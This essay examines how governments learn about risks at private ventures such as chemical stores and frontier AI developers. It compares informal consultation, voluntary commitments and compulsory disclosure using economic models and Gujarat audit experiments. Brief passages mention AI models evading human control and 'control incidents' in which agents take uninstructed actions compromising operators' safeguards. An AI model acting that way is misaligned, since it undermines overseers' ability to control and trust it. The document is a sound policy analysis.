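# Informal and formal government oversight of private high-risk ventures

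## How governments learn about risky private ventures

Many private ventures, such as chemical stores, mines, passenger aircraft and large banks, could seriously harm people who have no part in them. Since about 2023 governments have also counted frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, among these ventures. The company usually knows more about the danger than the officials responsible for public safety. The law requires companies to disclose some facts to those officials. Officials learn many other facts through meetings, briefings and promises, where the company chooses what to tell them. Does this informal route leave regulators and ministers without facts they need, and if so, do legal duties to disclose supply those facts?

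The information gap is the difference between what a venture knows about its risks and what the responsible regulator or minister knows. For example, Tarn Ammonia, an invented company, stores liquid ammonia, which becomes a toxic gas when it escapes, in four chilled tanks beside a harbour town. In March its managers know three things that no official knows. A contractor has found shallow cracks in the welds of tank 3. A relief valve jammed in January, and an operator lowered the pressure by hand before anything leaked. From June the company plans to run all four tanks fuller than it ever has, to supply a new customer. Neither the managers nor any official knows that tank 4, which nobody has surveyed, has deeper cracks than tank 3.

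### Three channels and a scale of formality

Informal consultation means talks, briefings or correspondence between a firm and officials that no law requires and whose content the firm chooses. In April, Tarn's director visits the regulator. She describes the new customer because she wants goodwill for the June plan, and she truthfully says that the site has never had a release. She does not mention the cracks or the valve, and the official has no particular reason to ask about welds.

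A voluntary commitment is a firm's public or signed promise to share information or accept tests, and breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself. Suppose Tarn has signed an industry pledge to share "significant safety findings" with the regulator. Tarn now takes some risk by staying silent, because anyone who later sees the contractor's survey can accuse it of breaking its word. The official can also cite the pledge when he asks for surveys. But Tarn's managers still decide whether shallow cracks are significant, and they may sincerely conclude that the cracks are not.

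A formal disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give a named authority specified information at a specified time, with a penalty for failure. The event, date or threshold that makes the duty apply is its trigger. Suppose the law gives operators three days to report any failure of a relief valve and any weld crack deeper than two millimetres. Tarn then has to report the jammed valve in January, whatever its managers think of it. It does not have to report the survey that found cracks in tank 3, because they are only one and a half millimetres deep. It does not have to report the June plan either, because the law's drafters did not think of fill levels. None of the three channels reveals the state of tank 4, because Tarn itself does not know it.

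The channels differ in five features, which together make a scale of formality.

| Feature | Informal consultation | Voluntary commitment | Formal disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the firm tells | The firm, meeting by meeting | The firm, within the wording of its promise | The legislature or regulator |
| When | When either side wants to talk | At a time the promise names, if it names one | When the trigger occurs |
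| In what record | Officials' notes, if they take any | The promise itself, and sometimes what follows from it | A filing that the authority keeps |
| To whom | Whichever official the firm meets | The body named in the promise, which may have no power to act | A named authority |
| Penalty for silence or falsehood | None for silence; general law on fraud may cover a lie | Embarrassment and lost goodwill; general law on fraud may cover a lie | A legal penalty, such as a fine |

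Formal reporting requirements help only to the extent that they cover the right information. A list of reportable items may even lead firms to disclose less than they would have volunteered. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes such a list for AI models that companies use in-house, but concedes that developers could treat it as the most they need to disclose.

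### Licences, inspections and publication

A disclosure duty only gives the regulator information. The regulator that reads Tarn's valve report may have no power to close the site. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates registration and reporting, which show regulators what developers are doing, from safety standards and from enforcement, which includes licensing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes finer distinctions. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and treats powers to obtain models, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reports and the power to halt a model as four separate gaps.

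A licence is permission that a company needs before it may act and that the authority can refuse. Applicants usually have to disclose information to make their case. American drug companies, for example, submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, as Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). An authority learns less from a licence it grants once and never reviews. If Tarn won its licence ten years ago based on design drawings, the licensing file contains nothing about cracks that formed last winter.

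Inspection powers let officials look for themselves. Kwon and Casper give the example of American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. An inspector could find the cracks in tank 4 if he thought to look there and had the equipment. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a legal clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. These powers depend on officials choosing the right company and the right moment, and do not in themselves oblige anyone to report a problem without being asked.

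If Tarn had to publish its survey, parents at the nearby school could act on it, but a saboteur could also use it to choose a tank. A disclosure duty can avoid the risk of sabotage by requiring companies to report confidentially to an authority. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes different audiences for different kinds of information. Developers would share descriptions of current and upcoming training runs only with government. They would share safety test results, incidents and near misses with government, other developers and independent experts.

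### The two gaps

Public inquiries, official investigations that gather evidence after a disaster or scandal and report publicly, repeatedly find that information went missing between the firm and the regulator and between the regulator and the minister.

Suppose Tarn does report its jammed valve. An inspector reads the report, judges the matter minor and files it. In May a member of parliament asks the minister whether the harbour is safe. The minister's briefing note says only that the regulator is in regular contact with the operator, which is true but doesn't tell her about the valve. She needed a rule inside government about what the regulator must report upward, and how soon. A stricter duty on Tarn would not have helped, because Tarn had already complied. Inspectors can also know less than the minister, for example if Tarn's chairman tells her about the June plan over dinner.

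This second gap matters because ministers take decisions that experts cannot take for them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Ministers can hardly answer for a risk that their officials recorded but did not report to them.

### Frontier AI and the bodies that watch it

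Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could threaten public safety. Such a model could, for instance, evade human control or help a novice make a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

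Three government bodies recur in accounts of AI oversight. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By October, after the agreements were signed, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023, also tests models before release. It has no legal power to compel companies to share them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been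 able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

CAISI and UK AISI work mainly through voluntary commitments, while the AI Office and the few American states with reporting statutes can rely on formal duties. Some arrangements are partly voluntary. For certain AI systems under its sole supervision, the AI Office can send a "simple" request that the company is free to ignore, but it can fine the company for a false or misleading reply, according to Mondaq. Not every request with that label is optional. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office's first requests to providers of general-purpose models, in August 2026, were also titled "Simple request for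 information". Those providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring a request, according to Mondaq.

In the United States, CAISSI and two security agencies asked developers in October 2026 to share details of "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards. The guidance, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, also covers near misses. It specifies what to report and to whom, much as a statute would, but sets no penalty for failing to report. Even where a commitment exists, its terms may be unpublished. In September the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not compare developers'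 conduct with its terms.

AI oversight also has a gap between expert bodies and the people with power to act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, concluded in July 2026 that UK AISI has excellent technical capacity but little connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In Washington, officials recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to an office of the White House, according to two unnamed former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings, while others expect the move to give it more prominence and perhaps more money. An informal reporting line also makes it hard to establish afterwards what anyone passed on.

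### Why developers hold most of the information

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during training and how the model performed on internal tests. Much of this information never leaves the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some reasons for withholding it are respectable, since describing training data in detail may give away trade secrets or make the model easier to attack. Protecting the company's reputation is a less respectable reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that neither persuasion by insurers nor voluntary reporting schemes will get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation. This prediction is based on developers' incentives, and it would also apply to Tarn's valve.

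The imbalance in information is greatest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so officials can learn a good deal without the company's help. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces no such signals, even though the in-house versions may have fewer safeguards and permission to change the company's own code. They also describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to establish that a system falls under its authority, but needs that authority to get the information. A duty to report under clearly defined conditions can solve this problem because the developer has to come forward first, whereas a power to demand documents doesn't help if officials don't know which company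 to ask.

A government body that receives reports must also be able to use them. Kolt and colleagues say it should have security against leaks, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They note that early drafts of the EU AI Act left out foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models. If Tarn had sent its weld survey to an office with no metallurgist, the regulator would not have understood the findings.

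Developers do not know everything about their own models. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports remarks made that November by Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the AI Office. She said Brussels receives incident reports but lacks the overall picture, in part because companies are sometimes unaware of what their AI agents are doing. Requiring companies to disclose what they know cannot directly solve this problem, though requiring them to test their models and report the results might.

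### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Economists can use theory to work out when a company with private knowledge has reason to share it and when it does better to keep quiet. The answers depend on assumptions that can be checked against a real venture, such as whether officials know that a survey exists. In experiments, researchers put people in the position of Tarn's director and vary the rules. They can isolate the effect of a duty or a penalty this way, but the stakes are small and the settings are artificial. Before-and-after studies of real disclosure laws measure what changed in an industry once reporting became compulsory. Researchers have to separate the law's effect from other changes in those years, and a rise in reported accidents may only mean that firms have stopped hiding them.

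Public inquiries can provide a detailed account of who knew what and when, often from internal papers and sworn testimony, which the other methods cannot. They can trace a single fact from an engineer's notebook to where it stopped being passed on, but they study failures and seldom the informal arrangements that worked. The record of frontier AI since 2023 bears most directly on whether its developers should face compulsory reporting, but it is short, and much of it consists of what the developers chose to reveal.

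## What theory predicts about voluntary and compulsory disclosure

One strand of economic theory implies that governments hardly need to require disclosure. If officials treat every silent firm as the most dangerous kind, nearly every firm does better by telling them the truth. Economists call this unravelling. Later work identified conditions under which only some firms disclose, and other conditions under which a duty to disclose makes firms less willing to look for problems.

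### How silence unravels

Suppose a country has many firms that each run a chemical store. Each store has a risk level from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), and the five levels are equally common. Every firm knows its own store's level and can prove it, for instance by handing over a survey. A firm may keep quiet but may not lie. Officials know how common each level is but not the level of any particular firm's store, and every firm wants them to think its risk is as low as possible.

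If all the firms keep quiet, officials can only assume that each one is average, at level 3. Firms at levels 1 and 2 then gain by proving that they are safer. Once they do, the silent firms are at levels 3, 4 and 5 and average 4, so firms at level 3 gain by disclosing too. That leaves levels 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so the level 4 firms disclose. Only level 5 firms are still silent, and officials correctly take silence to mean level 5, so they learn every firm's risk without requiring any firm to report it.

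Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the logic with boxes of apples. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" on a box should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. A box with no label presumably holds none. Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist that deals with each customer only once, and found that even this seller discloses everything. He concluded that the law need not compel disclosure where it costs nothing.

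Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, such as a regulated firm reporting to its regulator. The firm can report or conceal any of its data but cannot falsify them. In one outcome of this game, the regulator ignores every report and the firm never reports anything useful. Milgrom set this outcome aside because a sensible regulator would not ignore precise and relevant evidence. In every remaining outcome, the firm discloses everything that matters to the regulator's decision.

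Unravelling works only if suspicion hurts the firm. A buyer who suspects that a box is empty pays less for it. But if an official suspects that Tarn Ammonia has cracked tanks and the official has no power to act, Tarn's director has no reason to produce the survey. Unravelling should therefore work better when a firm needs a licence than when its director makes a courtesy visit, because a licensing authority can refuse an applicant who leaves out the evidence.

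### When a silent firm may have nothing to tell

Officials often do not know whether a firm has any evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the equivalent problem in company finance, where managers are reluctant to release information that would move the share price, such as earnings forecasts. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no forecast or is withholding a bad one.

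Take ten chemical stores. Five have never tested their tanks and do not know their risk level. The other five have tested, and there is one at each level from 1 to 5. An untested firm cannot prove anything, so it is silent whatever happens. Suppose the tested firms at levels 4 and 5 also keep quiet. Officials then face seven silent firms. The five untested ones have an average level of 3, which gives a total of 15, and the other two add 4 and 5. The average for silence is

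(15 + 4 + 5) ÷ 7 = 24 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.43.

Unravelling stops at level 3, because no firm now wants to change its behaviour. The firm at level 3 prefers to prove its level, because 3 is better than 3.43. The firm at level 4 stays silent, because disclosure would move it from an assumed 3.43 to a proven 4, and the firm at level 5 has even more reason to stay silent.

How far disclosure spreads depends on how many firms have no evidence. If only one firm in ten had none, officials would estimate a silent firm's level at about 4.29, so level 4 firms would rather disclose. With these five levels, once more than one firm in six has no evidence, level 4 firms do better to stay silent, because officials can't tell them from firms without evidence.

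The officials in this example estimate silent firms at 3.43, which is the true average of the seven silent firms. But even though everyone reasons perfectly, the officials cannot tell which two of the seven know that they are dangerous, and an inspector with time for one visit needs to know that.

Milgrom acknowledged this limit. His result requires a listener who can check both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also found that when the listener can absorb only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker always picks the most favourable ones. If Tarn's managers know twenty relevant things and the April meeting has time for three, the official hears the best three. He can infer that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three, but he does not learn that one of them is a jammed valve.

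In a footnote, Grossman added a further exception for cases with too many potentially relevant facts for a buyer to ask about each one. The buyer of a house, for example, doesn't know which of its countless possible defects to ask about, and reporting the known defects costs the seller much less than vouching for every pipe and beam. A legal duty to disclose anything important could help here. But Grossman noted that when something goes wrong under such a broad duty, buyers sue and search the seller's files for omissions, so sellers protect themselves by disclosing enormous amounts of material, much of it irrelevant. A regulator could also struggle to find the cracked weld in a thousand-page filing. Grossman asked readers to treat his case against disclosure laws with "extreme caution", because it fails when disclosure is costly.

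### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

So far we have assumed that the number of untested firms is fixed. In practice, firms choose whether to test, and disclosure rules affect that choice. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built a model in which each firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Customers buy less when they expect more harm, and they cannot tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested its product.

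The ten chemical stores show how the incentive works, with officials in place of customers. Suppose that a firm's payoff falls by one unit for each level of risk that officials attribute to it. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that does not test is silent, and officials put it at 3.43. A firm that tests has an equal chance of finding each level. It reveals a 1, 2 or 3 and conceals a 4 or 5, so officials will on average put it at

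(1 + 2 + 3 + 3.43 + 3.43) ÷ 5 ≈ 2.57.

Testing is therefore worth 3.43 − 2.57, or about 0.86, to the firm. It will pay for any test that costs less than that.

Now suppose the law requires firms to disclose any test results they have, and firms obey. Officials know that a silent firm has not tested, so they assume it is average, at 3. A firm that tests must report the result, which is also 3 on average. Testing therefore gains a firm nothing, and if tests cost anything, no firm will test.

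| | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure of results |
|---|---|---|
| Level officials assume for an untested firm | 3.43 | 3 |
| Average level they assume for a firm that tests | 2.57 | 3 |
| Value of testing to the firm | 0.86 | 0 |
| What officials learn if half the firms can test for less than 0.86 | The exact level of three firms in ten | Nothing about any particular firm |

The 0.86 has two equal parts, and a duty to disclose removes both. About 0.43 comes from being able to hide a bad result, and the other 0.43 comes from avoiding the suspicion that falls on untested firms, which officials rate at 3.43 although their true average is 3.

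The zero in the table results from the simple payoffs. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that learns its product's risk can adjust its price, so testing keeps some value even when disclosure is compulsory. But testing is always worth less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Real firms also have other reasons to test. Tarn, for example, would lose a valuable tank if a weld gave way, so it may survey its welds whatever the reporting rules are.

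Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either regime can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which one is. Their argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for dangerous ventures than for consumer products. Firms run more tests under voluntary disclosure, but the public learns only the good results of those extra tests because firms suppress the bad ones. Good results help a shopper, who can buy a safe product that she would otherwise have avoided, but a regulator trying to prevent a disaster mostly needs the bad results.

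The model assumes that firms cannot use what they learn to make the product safer. Without that assumption, there is a better argument for letting firms keep their results private. Suppose Tarn would survey tank 4 only if it could keep the findings to itself, and would then repair the cracks. The town would be safer even though no official heard about them. Under a duty to disclose, Tarn might leave the tank unexamined. How much this matters depends on how often firms fix the problems they find privately, which the theory doesn't settle.

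### Adding a duty to test

A disclosure duty discourages testing only if firms can choose not to test. If the law requires all ten stores to test and report the results, officials learn all ten risk levels, including the 4s and 5s. Polinsky and Shavell likewise argue that if government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, compulsory disclosure would not reduce the information they acquire.

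In theory, a duty to test might be enough without a duty to disclose. Once officials know that every firm has a result, a silent firm can no longer pass for an untested one, and silence unravels from level 1 down to level 5, as in the first example. Regulators would be unwise to rely on this, because it works only if officials assume the worst about silent firms and those firms suffer as a result. But it shows that the problem in Dye's case comes from uncertainty about whether evidence exists.

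It is hard to specify which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider or for how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test how toxic the smoke is. Similarly, a rule requiring surveys of all tanks over twenty years old would miss tank 4 if it was newer. A general duty to test also makes some firms pay for tests that cost more than the information is worth. These problems are likely to be worse for AI developers, because their products change faster than bicycles do.

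Another possible answer is to make firms pay for all the harm they cause. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent under strict liability, where a firm must compensate victims however careful it was, because customers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk. Grossman gave warranties a similar role, since a seller who cannot prove a product is good can promise to pay if it fails. Both solutions assume that the firm can afford to pay. A large ammonia release could easily cost more than Tarn is worth, and money does not adequately compensate for deaths.

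Any disclosure duty also needs some way to catch firms that hide results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors cannot establish whether a firm has information about its risks, but that the state at least sometimes can, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. These powers give formal law an important advantage over informal consultation, in which an official can only ask for information and cannot tell a firm that has no survey from one that is hiding its survey.

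### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

A firm that has broken a rule has a reason not to report itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a regulator can remove that reason without making violations more attractive. The regulator charges firms that report themselves the average penalty they would face if they kept quiet, which is the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

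Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites have broken a safety rule. The regulator inspects one site in five at random and fines each offender it catches £1 million. It makes 200 inspections and finds about 20 of the 100 violations. An offender who keeps quiet therefore faces an expected fine of £200,000.

The regulator now offers a fine of £200,000, or slightly less, to any offender that reports itself. Breaking the rule still costs a firm about as much as before, so the offer does not encourage violations, but all 100 offenders now have reason to report. The regulator still inspects one in five of the remaining 900 sites, or 180 in total. It collects about £20 million in fines either way, but it now learns of about 100 violations instead of 20.

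Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in how reporting saves on inspections and spares firms the risk of an uncertain penalty. They mention in a footnote that early reports can also reduce the harm, as when someone reports a toxic spill in time to contain it. For the regulator of a dangerous venture, this is probably the larger benefit.

Self-reporting helps inspectors achieve more, but the scheme still depends on inspections continuing. If the regulator visited only one site in fifty, a firm that broke the rule and stayed silent would expect to pay just £20,000, so it would turn down the offer of £200,000. Cutting the offer to £20,000 would make firms report again, but they would then have little reason to obey the safety rule. The regulator could raise the full fine instead, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

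Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why real offenders stay silent. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty. A firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is on the list of toxic substances. Some offenders also know that their own violation would be unusually hard to detect, so a discount based on the average chance of detection would not tempt them. Tarn's managers, for example, can be fairly confident that no inspector will ever learn of the jammed valve. American law on hazardous substances also punishes failure to report a release with fines or imprisonment, on top of any penalty for the release itself.

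### The case for informal regulation

Regulators may still have reason to use persuasion alongside legal duties. The best-known case for doing so is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe a pyramid of enforcement. Regulators start with persuasion, move up to warnings and penalties if a firm does not cooperate, and revoke its licence only as a last resort. They argue that persuasion works better when the firm knows the regulator can escalate. A firm with a problem then has a reason to disclose it early, while the regulator is still inclined to help.

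Under this approach, the regulator must be able to tell whether a firm is cooperating, which is hard if the firm controls the evidence. Tarn's director appeared fully cooperative in April, so a regulator following this approach would have stayed at the base of the pyramid and never found out about the valve.

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends a rougher form of informal oversight, in which an agency warns an industry of action to come instead of making a rule or bringing a case. Wu argues that threats are most useful when facts are unclear and changing quickly, such as just after the invention of a new technology, and much harder to justify in settled industries. By this test, regulators should write formal rules for ammonia tanks, which engineers have understood for generations, while frontier AI looks like a good candidate for informal oversight.

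Threats also have drawbacks. Brito (2014), in a reply to Wu, observes that agencies often turn to informal pronouncements to avoid executive review and other checks on their power. *Ruling by bullying*, a later paper on internet governance, describes threats of regulation as drawing on the state's power to regulate with the aim of leaving it unused. This saves the agency the work of making rules, but it does not produce regular filings. Applying Wu's argument to disclosure also raises a problem. An agency that threatens to regulate unless firms reveal their risks has to judge whether they have done so, which is hardest when the facts are unclear.

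*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) makes the most detailed argument about information itself. It points out that an agency often cannot reproduce a firm's knowledge through its own research. When the US Food and Drug Administration tried to find out whether cigarette makers added nicotine, its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. David Kessler, then head of the agency, got much more valuable information from inside the industry.

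Coglianese and colleagues doubt that agencies can get the information they need by compulsion alone. An agency needs legal authority to demand information, and the Food and Drug Administration had no general subpoena power it could use in making its tobacco rules. An agency also has to know what to ask for. Firms can delay by contesting a demand, and when they comply they rarely provide more than what was requested. A cooperative source will answer follow-up questions, explain the background and look for information the official did not know existed.

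A firm may become such a source if tighter rules would gain it more from its rivals than they would cost it. Unravelling works because safe firms want to stand out from dangerous ones, but Coglianese and colleagues consider information that would lead to tighter rules for a whole industry, which firms have a common interest in withholding. Suppose Tarn and a rival both know that a standard welding method tends to crack. If either tells the regulator, both will have to survey all their tanks, at £5 million each, so neither gains by speaking. But if the rival has newer tanks, it might pay only £1 million for surveys and win £2 million of business from Tarn, whose costs have gone up. The rival would then be £1 million better off if the regulator knew.

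Regulators should look for firms whose interests differ in this way, and create such differences if necessary. Coglianese and colleagues argue that these approaches work best informally and out of sight, because other firms may punish an informant. Administrative law should therefore leave some room for private contact between officials and firms, even if this reduces transparency.

This argument supports informal consultation well for hazards that several firms know of, but it gives little reason to rely on consultation to reveal a problem at a single site. No competitor knows about Tarn's jammed valve, so the regulator cannot use rivalry between firms to get Tarn to disclose it. Coglianese and colleagues also write mainly about how agencies gather facts for writing rules. An agency drafting a welding standard can wait months for an engineer to volunteer information, but it needs to know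 about a failing tank much sooner.

### The assumptions that decide between the models

These theories seem to lead to contradictory advice because they rest on different assumptions about the firm and the regulator. Most of these assumptions can be checked for a particular venture.

| Question about the venture | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do officials know that the firm has evidence? | Silence looks damning, so firms tend to speak | Dangerous firms can hide among untested ones |
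| Can officials make a firm suffer for staying silent? | Firms have a reason to answer suspicion | Suspicion changes nothing |
| Can the firm choose not to test? | A duty to disclose may reduce testing | A duty to disclose delivers bad results as well as good |
| Is there a real chance that officials will detect a hidden violation? | A reduced penalty can bring in reports | A discount has little effect |
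| Do officials know what to ask for? | They can write a specific duty | They need a broad duty or a cooperative source |
| Would the news lead to tighter rules for the whole industry? | Firms share an interest in silence, unless some would gain from the rules | Safer firms want to stand out |

Whether officials know that evidence exists probably matters most, because it affects both informal consultation and compulsory disclosure. Officials who don't know this cannot interpret a firm's silence in consultation or tell which firms are breaking a duty to disclose. Requiring firms to carry out specified tests helps in both cases, because officials then know what results every firm should have and can ask better questions in meetings.

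In the models, the better policy for a danger that officials already understand is a duty to test and report, backed by inspections and a lower penalty for firms that come forward. Informal consultation is more useful for dangers that nobody in government has thought of yet. Tarn's regulator could have heard about the June plan in a meeting, but only if the director chose to bring it up.

All these models except Kaplow and Shavell's also assume that listeners draw the right conclusion when a firm says nothing. A busy official may not notice what is missing from a briefing, and experimenters have tested whether listeners are as sceptical of silence as the theory requires.

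## Experiments and before-and-after studies of disclosure rules

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people treat silence as bad news. A sender privately sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it truthfully to a receiver or sends a blank message. The receiver then guesses the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. This is the unravelling problem with the scale reversed, since high numbers are good news here. Every sender has a number to show, so a fully sceptical receiver should take a blank message to mean 1.

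Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they weren't shown. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected each other to do. Senders' expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Senders seem to have withheld bad numbers because they correctly predicted that doing so would benefit them.

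Unravelling can stop if officials trust silent firms even slightly too much. Suppose five chemical stores have tested their tanks, with one store at each risk level from 1 to 5, and officials assume that a silent store is at level 3.5. The stores at levels 4 and 5 then prefer to stay silent. Their true average is 4.5, so officials underestimate it by a whole level, whereas in the earlier example with untested firms they had the right average.

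Receivers were too trusting when they got no repeated feedback, and regulators of dangerous ventures rarely get any. The official who met Tarn Ammonia's director in April will learn that he was too trusting only if a tank leaks or someone else examines the welds. An experienced inspector may well be more suspicious than a player in a laboratory, but the players knew there was a number to hide, while the official doesn't know a survey exists.

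### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

The law can require firms to report, but they may then file false reports. The best evidence on this is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit with the regulator. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and submits the results by 15 February. A plant that fails to file risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000,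 so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010. To measure the plants' actual pollution, they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

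Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously in a narrow band just under the limit.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
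| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The repeat measurements also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so the regulator had been missing information about very clean plants as well as violators. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number slightly below the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

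Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Independent engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the rechecks more closely earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

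About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

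Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It had used those penalties in the year before the experiment, when it cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Honest reports probably would have had much less effect if they had gone to an office with no such power.

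The researchers introduced the four changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay mattered, but this comparison wasn't randomised.

The reform also did not increase the share of plants that filed. Each year, between 64% and 74% of plants in each group filed, despite the threat of closure. Some of the others had shut or were not eligible, but some chose not to file. Before the experiment, the regulator had given the audits it received only a cursory review because it thought they were unreliable. Industry had asked the High Court to scrap the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

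Tarn's own survey has the same weakness, because Tarn chose the contractor and pays it. If the law requires operators to report weld cracks deeper than two millimetres, a contractor that wants to be hired again has a reason to record a deeper crack as 1.9 millimetres. When companies have a duty to test and report, someone else needs to choose the tester, or at least repeat some of the tests.

### Where officials send inspectors

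In a second trial with the Gujarat regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) doubled the rate of inspection at a group of plants and required that the extra visits go to plants chosen at random. Compliance improved only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspectors were going to the wrong plants, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials had chosen themselves. When officials chose, they concentrated heavily on the plants they thought were dirtiest. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while the worst suspects might get ten. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

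The threefold figure comes from simulations that assume officials choose their targets to reduce pollution as much as possible. A regulator that spared its friends' plants from inspection would reduce pollution less. But the trial showed that officials had useful knowledge of which plants were worst, which a fixed rule treating all plants alike would not have used.

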